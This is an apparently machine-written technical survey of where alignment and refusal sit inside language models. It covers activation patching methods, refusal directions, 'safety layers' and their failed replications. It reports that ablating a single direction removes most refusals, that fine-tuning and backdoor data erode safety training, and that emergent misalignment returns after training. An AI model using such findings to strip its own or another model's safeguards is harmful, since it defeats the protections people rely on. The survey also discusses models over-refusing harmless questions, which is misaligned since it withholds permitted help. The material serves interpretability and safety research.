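# Where alignment behaviour sits inside language models: critical layers, low-rank activation shifts and the evidence from causal patching

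## Layers, directions and the claim that alignment is localised

Alignment training follows a language model's training on raw text and gets the model to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Interpretability researchers study the numbers a model computes on the way to its output, and some have tried to locate the change that alignment training makes to those numbers. They often conclude that a few layers carry most of the change and that it points in few directions. For example, *Alignment Is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) concludes from one pair of small models that alignment by human preference is, at least for some models, "a directional, low rank process, rather than diffuse". That conclusion combines several claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

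### How a transformer processes text

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The list has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. This vector starts off the token's residual stream, which then passes through a stack of layers: 16 in Chaudhury's model, Llama-3.2-1B, and 96 in GPT-3. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write one layer's work as a sum:

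h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the stream at one token position after layer l, a(l) is what the layer's attention heads add, and m(l) is what its MLP adds. Attention heads move information from earlier token positions to the current one, and the MLP transforms each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream into a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and the scores are converted into probabilities. An activation is any intermediate number or vector the model computes.

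Because layers only add, the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything earlier layers contributed. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) conclude that information, once added, stays in the stream until a later layer deletes it, which matters for every study of where a behaviour is located.

### What alignment training changes

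A base model continues the text it is given. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large base model prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplies George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and some calendar trivia. Instruction tuning corrects this by training the model on good answers written by people, which makes it more likely to produce similar answers.

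Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also uses comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied a version of it to GPT-3. People ranked several outputs for the same prompt, a reward model learned to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning trained the language model towards outputs with high predicted reward. Labellers preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

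*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which drops the separate reward model. DPO takes pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and raises the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. It gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. Developers now often add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

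These objectives score whole answers without specifying which layers or directions should change, and the optimiser can alter any trainable weight. If the change turns out to be confined to a few layers or directions, that is a finding about what training does, because the objectives don't require it.

### Directions, projections and rank

Suppose the residual stream had only three numbers. Two harmful prompts give the activations (5, 6, 1) and (3, 4, 3), and two harmless prompts give (2, 0, 2) and (0, 2, 2). The means are (4, 5, 2) and (1, 1, 2), so the difference of means is (3, 4, 0). Dividing this by its length, 5, gives the unit vector (0.6, 0.8, 0). Researchers call a unit vector of this kind a direction.

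Projecting an activation onto the direction means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The projections are 7.8 and 5.0 for the harmful prompts and 1.2 and 1.6 for the harmless ones, so a cut-off at 3 separates them. A simple classifier like this is called a probe. Subtracting 7.8 times the direction from (5, 6, 1) leaves (0.32, −0.24, 1), whose projection is zero. This removes the activation's component along the direction and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged.

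The rank of a set of vectors is the smallest number of directions needed to rebuild them all. An activation shift is the aligned model's activation minus the base model's on the same prompt. If the shifts on three prompts are (3, 4, 0), (6, 8, 0) and (0, 0, 1), they can be stacked as the rows of a matrix. Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds perpendicular directions that together rebuild the matrix and gives each a singular value, which measures the combined size of the shifts along that direction. Here it finds (0.6, 0.8, 0), with a singular value of about 11.2, and (0, 0, 1), with a singular value of 1, so the rank is 2.

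Real activations contain noise in every direction, so their exact rank is high and not very informative. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, instead use effective rank, which is the smallest number of directions whose squared singular values reach a chosen share of the total. The squared singular values in the example are 125 and 1, so the leading direction holds 99.2% of the total and the effective rank is 1 at a 95% threshold. At 99.5% it would be 2. The 95% threshold discards the direction that holds the third prompt's entire shift, so a small share of the variance may be all that matters for some inputs.

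### From gender bias and facts to refusal

For much of the 2010s, researchers who wanted to know what a network represented trained probes on it. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, objected that a probe shows only a correlation, because the network may never use what the probe finds. They instead used a method from causal inference that measures how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, called a mediator. For example, a drug may cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which also affects their health, so the aspirin mediates part of the drug's effect. Vig and colleagues treated neurons and attention heads as mediators between a model's input and its output.

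In their example, the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4% after the prompt "The nurse said that", a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to 13.1. To find one component's share of that change, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set the component to the value it takes under "man". Relatively few components accounted for much of the effect, and some amplified one another. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, trace the first such interventions to 2017 and 2018 and credit this work with making them popular.

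Meng and colleagues applied the idea to facts. They added noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "The Space Needle", until the model no longer gave the answer "Seattle", then restored single internal states one at a time. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring one state in layer 15, at the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 points. They then changed facts in the model by editing a single middle-layer MLP. Later work followed this pattern of finding a location and intervening there, though facts are an unusually convenient case. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) points out that a fact has a clear unit and a clear target output, and that it remains open whether other kinds of learning localise in the same way.

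Work on refusal shifted attention from components to directions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, reported that each of 13 chat models had one direction controlling refusal. Later work found more than one relevant direction. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that families of directions can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusing the same year. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal and found that their directions differ.

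### Place, rank and cause

Chaudhury concludes that the behaviour depends on a few layers, that the activation shift occupies few directions, and that changing those layers or directions changes the behaviour. The evidence comes from running 80 preference pairs through one base model and its instruction-tuned version, and the three claims rest on different measurements. The claim about rank relies on an SVD of the aligned model's activations, which also contain whatever the two models share, so it does not directly measure the rank of the shift.

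Alignment behaviour can be localised to one layer without being low-rank. For example, copying layer 8 from the aligned model into the base model might restore refusal when copying any other layer does nothing. But if the shift at layer 8 points in a different direction for each topic, such as weapons or medicine, no small set of directions would capture it.

Refusal can involve few directions without being confined to one place in the model. Arditi and colleagues suppressed refusal by removing a direction at every layer and token position, but induced it by adding the same direction at only one layer. Even for a single direction, the two tests suggest different degrees of localisation. *Stories in Space* (2026) found something similar with happiness. When steering (adding a direction while the model runs) was applied at one layer, its effect faded within a few layers, whereas steering over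 a range of layers affected the output.

A change can also sit in one layer, along one direction, and have no effect on the output if no later layer uses it. *Representation Without Control* (2026) warns that this can happen with any linearly readable signal. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) describes a check against it. The study measured which layers a system prompt alters most, then restored the no-prompt activations at the five most altered layers and, separately, at the five least altered, on ten coding queries per model. A model passed only if restoring the most altered layers affected the output more.

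A causal effect alone does not show where alignment is located, since replacing every activation in the base model with the aligned model's must produce the aligned output. Narrower interventions can also fail to find a location. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) copied activations one layer at a time from a run with the correct answer into a run with a wrong one, and found no layer or band of layers responsible for recovery. The paper rightly leaves open whether the process is spread over many layers or is local but missed by single-layer copying.

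### Reading, changing and computing

The location of a feature such as harmfulness can mean the layer that computes it, the layers where a probe can read it, or the layers where an intervention on it can change behaviour. These can differ even when the mechanism is very local. Suppose layer 5 computes that a prompt is harmful and adds the result to the residual stream, and layer 12 uses it to start a refusal. A probe can read the result from layer 5 to the end, since nothing deletes it, but an intervention on it can affect the refusal only before layer 12 uses it.

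*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) compares the layers where emotion is best read with those where it is best changed, in models that take text, sound and images. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a probe read emotion best at the last of 28 layers. Adding a "joy" direction there raised an outside classifier's joy score for the model's text by 0.02, no more than a random direction did. Adding it at four earlier layers together raised the score by 0.55, so the paper's headline figure of a 26-fold gap compares four layers with one. Layer 18 alone gave 0.15, about seven times the last layer's effect, with a confidence interval that just includes zero. The results across three models are more persuasive, since the best layer for steering fell between 48% and 74% of the way through the network, while the best layer for reading ranged from 29% to 100%.

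The gap between the best layers for reading a property and for steering it does not appear in every model. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) compared two models that generate text by gradual refinement and share an architecture but not a training objective. In one, reading worked best at layer 8 and steering at layers 5 to 7. The other had no such gap, and steering worked far better at layers 8 to 10 than at layers 5 to 7.

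As with layers, the direction that best separates cases is not always the best one to add to change behaviour. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found this in a study of conflicting instructions. It also shows that an apparent change in behaviour can mislead, because one setting earned a compliance score of 0.276 although 98.3% of its outputs were repetition loops. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found a difference in activations between giving in to a user and agreeing on the facts, but adding a single direction to the residual stream could not change one without changing the other.

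Computation is the hardest of the three to locate. Meng and colleagues restored a clean state while holding the later MLPs at their corrupted values. Restoring states in the lowest layers then no longer recovered the fact, though restoring states in higher layers kept most of its effect. Changing the low-layer states could therefore change the answer, but MLPs further up recalled the fact. A successful edit does not locate the computation either, because, as *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) argues, it does not show that the edited component was necessary or the best one to edit.

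### Brittleness, monitoring and repair

These distinctions matter in practice because each use of the research relies on a different claim. The worry that safety training is brittle relies on the claims about rank and causation. Arditi and colleagues found that interfering with one direction removed most refusals in models of up to 72 billion parameters, which is alarming whether or not that direction is localised to a particular layer.

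Monitoring only requires a probe that detects the signal reliably. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) examined medical errors that a probe could detect but steering did not fix. The probe's confidence in a case was uncorrelated with how much steering helped (−0.002), and 88% of the signal overlapped with activity the model needed for the task. The paper instead used the signal to decide when the model should abstain.

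Targeted repair requires the strongest form of localisation, because the chosen location must remain the right one as training continues. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad data produces bad behaviour well beyond that data's domain. It penalised the internal features involved at layer 20 during fine-tuning, but misalignment re-emerged after two epochs on financial data, reaching about 32%. Copying the original model's activations back in before layer 20 reduced misalignment more than copying them in at layer 20 or later, which suggests that the renewed misalignment depended on changes in earlier layers.

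## How activation patching works

In activation patching, researchers run a model on one input, save some of the numbers it computes, and substitute them into a run on another input to see how the output changes. Vig and colleagues' experiment on gender and Meng and colleagues' experiment on facts were early versions. The results depend on several choices that are easy to overlook.

### The procedure

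Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, explain the method with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Paris" and "Rome". The test takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the source prompt, here the one about the Eiffel Tower, and save its activations.
2. Run the model on the target prompt, here the one about the Colosseum, and record the output.
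3. Run the target prompt again, but overwrite one activation with the value saved from the source run. The model then recomputes everything that depends on that activation.

If the third run gives "Paris", the copied activation was enough to switch the answer. Researchers usually repeat the third run for each layer, position or component they want to test.

The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) again uses the Colosseum sentence as the target. A source prompt about the Louvre traces how the model handles the landmark, while an Italian version of the same sentence traces how it handles the language. Patching cannot detect components that do the same thing on the source and target prompts, because copying their activations changes nothing. Likewise, in a study of refusal, if a harmful prompt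 and a harmless one also differ in topic, a patch between them transfers information about the topic as well as the harm.

The prompts should also match token by token, so that each copied activation lands in the corresponding position. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026, *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*) studied what models do when a comment or function name contradicts the code, for example by mentioning odd numbers where the code tests for even ones. They wrote 45 sets of short Python programs in which every edit took up the same number of tokens in all four models they tested.

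### Scoring a patch

Most studies score the output by a margin, such as the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Recovery is the share of the gap between the two unpatched runs that the patch closes:

recovery = (patched margin − target margin) / (source margin − target margin)

If the source margin is +2, the target margin is −1 and the patched margin is +1.1, recovery is 2.1 / 3 = 0.7. Recovery is 0 if the patch doesn't change the margin and 1 if it reproduces the source margin. It is below 0 if the patch moves the margin away from the source margin, and above 1 if the patch moves it past the source margin.

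Recovery becomes unreliable when the two runs barely differ. With margins of +0.02 and −0.02, a shift of 0.03 logits gives a recovery of 0.75, though the model's preference has hardly changed. Abdelsalam and colleagues therefore checked their results using only pairs whose margins differed by at least 0.1 logits.

A patch can also score well by damaging the model. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the target run usually gives its own answer a high probability, so any damage that flattens the model's output will raise the margin. In the example above, a patch that made "Paris" and "Rome" equally likely would have a margin of 0 and a recovery of 0.33, even if it carried no information about Paris. Checking the two logits separately shows when this has happened.

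### Sufficiency and necessity

Researchers often call the prompt that produces the behaviour clean and the other corrupted. Copying an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying from the corrupted run into the clean run tests whether the clean activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda call these denoising and noising, and stress that they aren't symmetric.

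For example, imagine that component A responds to harmful content and component B responds to requests for help. The model might refuse only when both are active, or when either one is. Patching A alone then gives opposite results in the two directions:

| How the model refuses | Restoring A in the corrupted run | Corrupting A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Needs both A and B | No effect | Refusal disappears |
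| Needs only one of them | Refusal returns | No effect |

A study that patches in only one direction can therefore miss a component that matters. Backup heads in real models, which become active when another attention head fails, resemble the second case. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup restored about 70% of the lost effect, so the original component was still detectable but looked much less important than it was.

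They also describe a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to the combination. With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising shows that the head, the neuron and both words are necessary. Denoising finds only the neuron. Restoring the neuron's activation from the clean run recovers "Prize" even though the head remains corrupted, because that activation already includes the head's contribution.

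A successful denoising patch shows that the copied activations form a cross-section of the circuit, a set of points through which the relevant information passes. A successful noising patch shows that a component is part of the circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda limit both conclusions to the difference between the chosen prompts and to the kind of prompts tested. Neither result shows that the components found are the smallest sufficient set. A recovery near 1 also does not prove that the set is complete, because some heads push the model away from the right answer, and omitting them can offset the omission of helpful heads.

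### From whole layers to single directions

A patch can replace the entire residual stream at a layer, the stream at one token position, the output of an MLP or attention head, or a single neuron. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large patches and then narrowing down. Large patches are more likely to have an effect, but they make it harder to tell which part was responsible.

Researchers can also patch along one direction and leave the rest of the activation alone. If r is a unit vector, the new activation is:

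h_new = h_target + [(h_source − h_target) · r] r

The dot product measures how far apart the two activations are along r, and the formula moves the target along r by that amount. Suppose r is the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) from the earlier example, the source is the harmful activation (5, 6, 1), and the target is the harmless activation (2, 0, 2). The difference between them is (3, 6, −1), and its projection onto r is 6.6. Adding 6.6 times r to the target gives (5.96, 5.28, 2). The target's projection onto r is now 7.8, the same as the source's, and its component perpendicular to r is unchanged.

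Researchers can test a proposed refusal direction by patching only the activation's component along that direction, which avoids also copying the topic and wording of the source prompt. However, combining this component with the rest of the target prompt's activation may create a state that no real prompt produces, or one that affects the output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

### Path patching

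An ordinary patch affects every later component that reads the altered activation. Path patching limits the change to a chosen route. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, explain the idea with a two-layer network:

output = f1(f0(x) + x) + f0(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path to the output, and path patching can change one appearance at a time. Let f0 double its input and f1 triple it. With x = 1, the output is 12. Changing f0's input to 2 in both places where f0 appears raises the output from 12 to 20. Changing only the copy of f0's output that goes into f1 raises it from 12 to 18, so 6 of the 8 points pass through f1 and the other 2 go directly to the output.

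*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) introduced path patching to study how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". The procedure changes one attention head, the sender, freezes the other heads at their original values, and records what a later component, the receiver, then computes. A final run changes only the receiver, which removes every route that passes through another head.

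Path patching can also measure how much an explanation leaves out. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used a two-layer model to test the standard account of induction heads, which continue text that has appeared before. The account captured only part of what the heads did. Its paths scored 28.2% on a scale where 0% meant doing no better than ignoring the induction heads and 100% meant matching the model's loss on every example. Adding paths through other first-layer heads raised the score to 48.6%.

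### Attribution patching

Exact patching needs a separate run for each component on each prompt. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads would need 1,024 runs per prompt for the heads alone, and it has far more neurons than heads. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find gradients. The gradient gives the rate at which the margin changes as each number in an activation changes, so the estimate is:

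estimated effect = gradient · (source activation − target activation)

If the gradient is (0.5, −0.2) and the activations differ by (2, 1), the estimate is 0.8. This first-order approximation assumes that the margin changes at a constant rate from the target activation to the source activation.

That assumption often fails. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared attribution patching estimates with exact patches in 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects, and it exceeded 40% in all five tests of factual recall. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by the estimate. Most of the error came from how later layers responded to the change.

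Zhang and Wang's correction adds a second-order term to account for how the gradient changes. On Llama-3.1-8B, applying it in five small steps cut the error on a name-completion task from 19.8% to 3.5%, but on factual recall only from 53.2% to 48.7%. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) instead uses exact patches on a small sample of components to correct the estimates for the others. This works because errors on the same prompt tend to have the same sign, and it reduced the error by up to 26%.

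Attribution patching can miss components, which is a particular danger when trying to locate a behaviour. *AtP* (2024) identifies two causes. When a head's attention is saturated, a small change barely affects it and the gradient is close to zero, even if a full patch would redirect the head. Large positive and negative effects can also cancel out. Attribution patching is therefore best used to shortlist components for exact patching, roughly as Neel Nanda proposed in the original post, *Attribution Patching: Activation Patching At Industrial Scale*.

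### Changing the model instead of the prompt

Cross-model patching keeps the input fixed and copies activations between two models. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) introduced it to find out why two versions of Llama-7B fine-tuned on arithmetic were better than the original at tracking which object was in which box. The fine-tuned models scored 82% and the original 66%. Certain attention heads retrieve the object's name, and replacing their outputs in the original model with those from either fine-tuned model closed the whole gap.

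That result was not guaranteed, because fine-tuning could have changed how the model encodes information, leaving the original model's later layers unable to use the copied activations. A cross-model patch can therefore fail either because the activation doesn't matter or because the receiving model can't use it.

Patching in activations from a second model lets both runs use exactly the same words. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) used this method on a model trained on contradictory biographies. It took the activations from a model trained on a consistent biography of the same person, because a prompt about another person would have brought in unrelated differences between the two people.

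A successful patch does not show that training changed the patched component. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Weight Patching* that a component may only gather or amplify signals from earlier layers. Its activation then differs between the models because its input differs, even if its weights are the same.

### How results change with the corruption and the metric

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated several well-known experiments with different settings. They first compared two ways of corrupting a prompt: adding random noise to the key words, as Meng and colleagues had done, and swapping in similar words, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". They then restored the MLP outputs at the subject's last token in GPT-2 XL, in windows of five adjacent layers. The effect of restoring them peaked clearly around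 layer 16 with noise but not with word swaps. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that did not occur in training, and the name-completion task offers some evidence. On clean prompts, the heads that copy the answer put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. Under noise, they put 0.26 and 0.21 on the two names. Restoring the heads that normally direct their attention recovered the full margin after a word swap (1.04) but only about half of it after noise (0.49). On some arithmetic tasks, though, word swaps gave a sharper peak than noise did, so noise does not always exaggerate localisation.

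The results also depended on the metric. With word swaps, the total effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times the effect at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. Measuring by probability therefore makes the idea that facts are recalled at the subject's last token look much stronger.

Measuring probability can also miss components that suppress the right answer. In the name-completion task, the corrupted run gave the original answer an average probability of only 0.03, so patching could lower it by at most 0.03 on average. As a result, only one of the two known suppressing heads was detected using probability, while both were detected using logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda add that raising a logit by 2 can increase a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

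Patching several layers together produced a peak effect 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the separate effects, so a peak in a joint patch reflects the whole window of layers and not the middle layer alone. Zhang and Nanda recommend using word swaps and logit difference, and patching single layers first.

### What a curve over layers shows

A common experiment copies the whole residual stream at the last token position after layer 1, then after layer 2, and so on, and plots recovery against the layer. It is tempting to read the high points as the layers that produce the behaviour. The equation for the residual stream shows why that is a mistake. At the last position, the final state can be written as:

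h(L) = h(ℓ) + [a(ℓ+1) + m(ℓ+1)] + … + [a(L) + m(L)]

Here L is the last layer, and a and m are the contributions of attention and the MLP. A patch after layer ℓ replaces h(ℓ), which already contains everything that layers 1 to ℓ added at that position. Later patches carry over more of the source run's computation and leave less for the target run to recompute. After layer L, recovery is exactly 1, because the next token depends only on this final state. Before layer 1, if the prompts have the same length and end in the same token, the patch replaces a vector with an identical one and recovery is 0. The curve must therefore go from 0 to 1 on any task, even in a network with random weights.

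The layer where the curve rises is more informative, but it shows where attention heads brought information to the last position rather than where the model did the computation. Suppose one patch is made after layer 11 and another after layer 12. In both cases, layer 12 starts from the source run's state at the last position. The only difference is that its attention heads read the earlier positions from the target run in the first case and from the source run in the second. A rise at layer 12 therefore measures what its heads brought in from those positions. An MLP that uses only information already at the last position gives the same output in both cases, so it adds nothing to the curve.

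For example, suppose a head in layer 5 moves the information that a prompt is harmful to the last position, and an MLP in layer 12 turns it into a refusal. If no other relevant information moves between positions, recovery is 0 up to layer 4 and 1 from layer 5 onwards. The recovery curve is flat at layer 12, even though removing that layer's MLP would stop the refusal.

*Look Before You Leap* (2023) found a rise of this kind when Pythia-2.8b answered questions about short stories. Patches at the last position had no effect before layer 13, and after layer 27 they mostly produced the source run's answer. Patches at layers 15 and 16 made the model answer the source prompt's question using the target prompt's story. This effect appeared suddenly between layers 14 and 15, but the paper suggests that the model had processed much of the question earlier, at the question's own tokens, and that the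 jump occurs when the result reaches the last position.

A low score in early layers can be just as misleading. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) swapped names in a prompt and then restored the original states at certain marker tokens. Restoration stayed below 0.05 before layer 13, because information from the corrupted names reached the markers again in layers 13 to 16, undoing the repair. It passed 0.5 at layer 16, and copying any later state completed the repair. Blocking attention pointed to the same layers, which is better evidence than the curve alone. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) found that whole-state patches in Llama-3.1-8B could show that a switch between two sources of information was complete around layer 16, but not that attention in layers 13 to 16 had caused it.

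Patching the same information can also give full recovery in more than one place. In Abdelsalam and colleagues' study, the median best recovery was 1.01 at the edited tokens, around layer 2, and 1.00 at the last token, around layers 23 to 26. The same information passes through both places, so the scores cannot be added or used to decide which place matters more.

Copying the residual stream at every position has the same effect whichever layer is patched. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) copied the stream from a question about Australia's capital into a run on a question about the language of France. The small model SmolLM2-135M answered "Canberra" after a patch at any of its 30 layers, with exactly the same probabilities as in the source run. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for patches at only the tokens that differ between two prompts. If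 a patch replaces everything that attention reads from those tokens at every layer, all other positions must behave as they did in the source run. The proof also covers networks with random weights, so perfect recovery in such an experiment is not evidence of a mechanism.

These exact results require the same weights to process the copied state. When a patch goes from an aligned model into its base model, the base model's later layers process that state instead, so recovery can fall short of 1 even if the patch covers every position. Recovery in the last few layers is still a poor guide to where training changed the model, because only a normalisation step and the output matrix come between the final layer and the logits. If training left those two nearly unchanged, a late patch will reproduce the aligned model's output almost exactly, whether or not training changed the late layers.

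## Layer-by-layer measurements without intervention

Many claims about critical layers come from experiments simpler than patching. Researchers run a model on a set of prompts, save the activations at every layer and compare them. This takes little compute, because one run per prompt covers all the layers. But the researchers do not change any activations, so they cannot tell what would happen if an activation were different.

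### Safety layers

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, reported that a few adjacent layers in the middle of an aligned model are crucial for distinguishing malicious questions from normal ones. They took 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions and saved the activation at the last token after each layer. They then drew random pairs of questions and calculated the cosine similarity of the two activations, u and v:

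cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Plotting its average at each layer gives one curve for harmless–harmless pairs and another for harmless–harmful pairs. The curves coincide in the first few layers and then separate, with the gap widening quickly before it levels off. The layers where the gap opens and widens are the first estimate of the safety layers.

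To refine the boundaries, Li, Yao and colleagues did alter the model, multiplying all the parameters in a candidate range of layers by a constant. They extended the range one layer at a time and measured over-rejection, the tendency of aligned models to refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, by counting refusals on 731 such questions. With a constant above 1, the count should rise as layers that matter for safety are added and fall when other layers dilute the effect, so it should peak at the boundary.

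| Model | Number of layers | Safety layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32 | 6–12 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 32 | 6–14 |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | 32 | 11–15 |
| Gemma-2B-it | 18 | 6–11 |

"Middle" is a loose description, since the safety layers of all three 32-layer models lie in the first half.

### Attempts to replicate the boundaries

Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, repeated the procedure on the same four models with nine new sets of harmful questions, and the curves diverged at nearly the same layers. The gap therefore seems to depend little on which harmful questions are used. However, they used the same harmless questions each time, so any peculiarity of those questions would have affected all nine comparisons. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*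 (2025) found the same divergence in every aligned model it examined.

The refined boundaries did not replicate. The original code for counting refusals was unavailable, so Li, Su and colleagues used GPT-4 as a judge, after checking that its verdicts agreed closely with a person's. They could not reproduce the number of refusals reported for Llama-2 even before scaling any layers. They also tried two other sets of harmless but alarming questions. A single block of safety layers should produce one peak, but Llama-2 had several on the new sets. Across the question sets, the peaks fell at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29 in Llama-2 and at 13, 16 and 28 in Llama-3, compared with published upper boundaries of 14 and 12. For Phi-3, the constant was below 1, so the boundary should be a minimum, but neither new set produced a minimum.

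The location of safety-critical parameters may also depend on the type of model. In *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, Qi, Wu and colleagues scored parameters by their expected effect on safety. In ordinary dense models, many of the critical ones were in the middle layers. In mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, they were in the MLPs of late layers.

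### Freezing the safety layers

Fine-tuning an aligned model for a new task can weaken its refusals. Li, Yao and colleagues proposed freezing the safety layers during fine-tuning. They reported that this preserved refusals much better than updating every layer, with similar performance on the new task. But freezing any group of layers limits what fine-tuning can change, so this comparison does not show that the choice of layers mattered.

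*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared freezing the published safety layers with freezing an equally wide block higher up. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, freezing the published layers gave no clear advantage in any of the four models. Freezing a region that Lee and colleagues had located by patching preserved refusals better than freezing the same number of layers elsewhere, but only when the training data contained few harmful examples.

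It is unclear how far this contradicts the original result. Lee and colleagues describe the earlier tests as using ordinary instructions or backdoor data, which trains a model to misbehave when a trigger appears. Baek's seminar slides on the original paper also list a test with harmful data. Either way, the published safety layers have not passed a test against an equal number of other layers.

### Whether alignment creates the gap

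Baek reports that Li, Yao and colleagues also ran the comparison on the models' pre-trained versions, except for Phi-3, which had no public pre-trained version. They concluded that the safety layers emerge from alignment training.

Lee and colleagues got a different result with probes. They scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. Probes trained on three base models scored 0.907 to 0.944, and probes trained on their aligned versions scored 0.946 to 0.976, so most of the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts was already readable before alignment.

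Both results could be right, because cosine similarity compares whole activations while a probe can pick out one direction. Suppose every activation has a component of 10 along a shared direction and 2 along a direction for its own topic, and harmful prompts also have 1 along a "harm" direction. Two harmless prompts are then 15.9 degrees apart, and a harmless and a harmful prompt are 16.9 degrees apart. The curves would nearly coincide, yet a probe could separate the prompts perfectly. If alignment training raised the harm component from 1 to 5, the second angle would grow to 30.3 degrees, opening a clear gap between the curves. Alignment may therefore amplify a distinction that the base model already makes, although the two studies used different models and prompts.

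Part of what a probe detects may also be vocabulary. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on word frequencies alone, and it scored 0.834 to 0.846 on their prompts, which came from a single dataset. It scored 0.992 on a more common pairing, harmful prompts from AdvBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, so a probe that separates those two sets almost perfectly is hardly better than a word-frequency classifier.

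### Critical layers found by kernel alignment

Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, looked for layers that fine-tuning would change most, using only the model as it stood beforehand. Their measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares how two layers arrange the same prompts. For each layer, the last-token activations form the rows of a matrix, and subtracting the average row centres it. If X₁ and X₂ are the centred matrices for two layers, then:

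CKA = ‖X₂ᵀX₁‖² / (‖X₁ᵀX₁‖ ‖X₂ᵀX₂‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For example, suppose the activations for four prompts, A to D, are single numbers. At layer 5 they are (1, 1, −1, −1), which groups A with B and C with D. If they are (−2, −2, 2, 2) at layer 6, CKA is (−8)² / (4 × 16) = 1, because the grouping is the same even though the numbers have changed. If they are instead (1, −1, 1, −1), A is grouped with C and B with D. The products of each prompt's activations at the two layers then sum to 0, so CKA is 0.

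Liu and colleagues scored each layer by its average CKA with neighbouring layers. A low score marks a change point, where the model changes how it represents the prompts relative to one another. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the main change points were between layers 8 and 14, and little changed after layer 15. The layers ranked similarly across five prompt datasets, with rank correlations between 0.76 and 0.95.

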